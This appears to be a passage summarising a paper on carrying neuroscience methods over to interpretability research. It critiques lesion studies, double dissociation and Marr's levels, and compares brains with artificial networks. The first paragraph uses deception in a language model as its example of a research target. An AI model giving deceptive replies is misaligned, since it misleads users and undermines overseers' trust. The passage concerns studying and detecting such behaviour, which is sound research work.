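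In their view, interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. To study deception in a language model, they would first define which replies count as deceptive and measure when such replies occur. They would then look for activity that separates deceptive from honest replies, and only then trace the units and connections involved. This order would have helped in the study of the video game microprocessor, where the effects of lesioning transistors were hard to interpret because "playing Donkey Kong" is not one computation.

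The chip also raises doubts about double dissociation, one of the tools He and colleagues recommend. In a double dissociation, damage to part A impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to part B does the reverse. They regard this as stronger evidence for separate functions than the effects of damaging a single part. But a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would make a perfect double dissociation, and it would be false to conclude that each transistor's function is specific to one game. The method works only if the two tasks isolate different computations, which a researcher at the start of a project doesn't yet know.

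The levels can be hard to separate. Some image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. One could say that both solve the same problem with different algorithms, or that the classifier solves a different problem, recognising textures. He and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably disagree about this. They also warn that a network may not have learned the task its builders intended, so knowing the training objective gives researchers only a partial advantage over neuroscientists.

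The analogy with brains can mislead in several ways. A biological neuron is a living cell with complex chemistry and distinct working parts, while an artificial unit adds up its inputs and applies one simple function. A single neuron may therefore do work that would take many artificial units, so finding that a network can work without most of its units is weak evidence that a brain can work without most of its neurons.

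Brains and artificial networks may also learn differently. Standard training adjusts every weight in a network to reduce one overall error, and neuroscientists still debate whether the brain does anything similar. He and colleagues suggest that if learning in the brain depends more on local signals, it may produce more separate modules. Functions would then be easier to localise in a brain than in a network, so failing to find a module in a language model would be weak evidence that the cortex lacks one.
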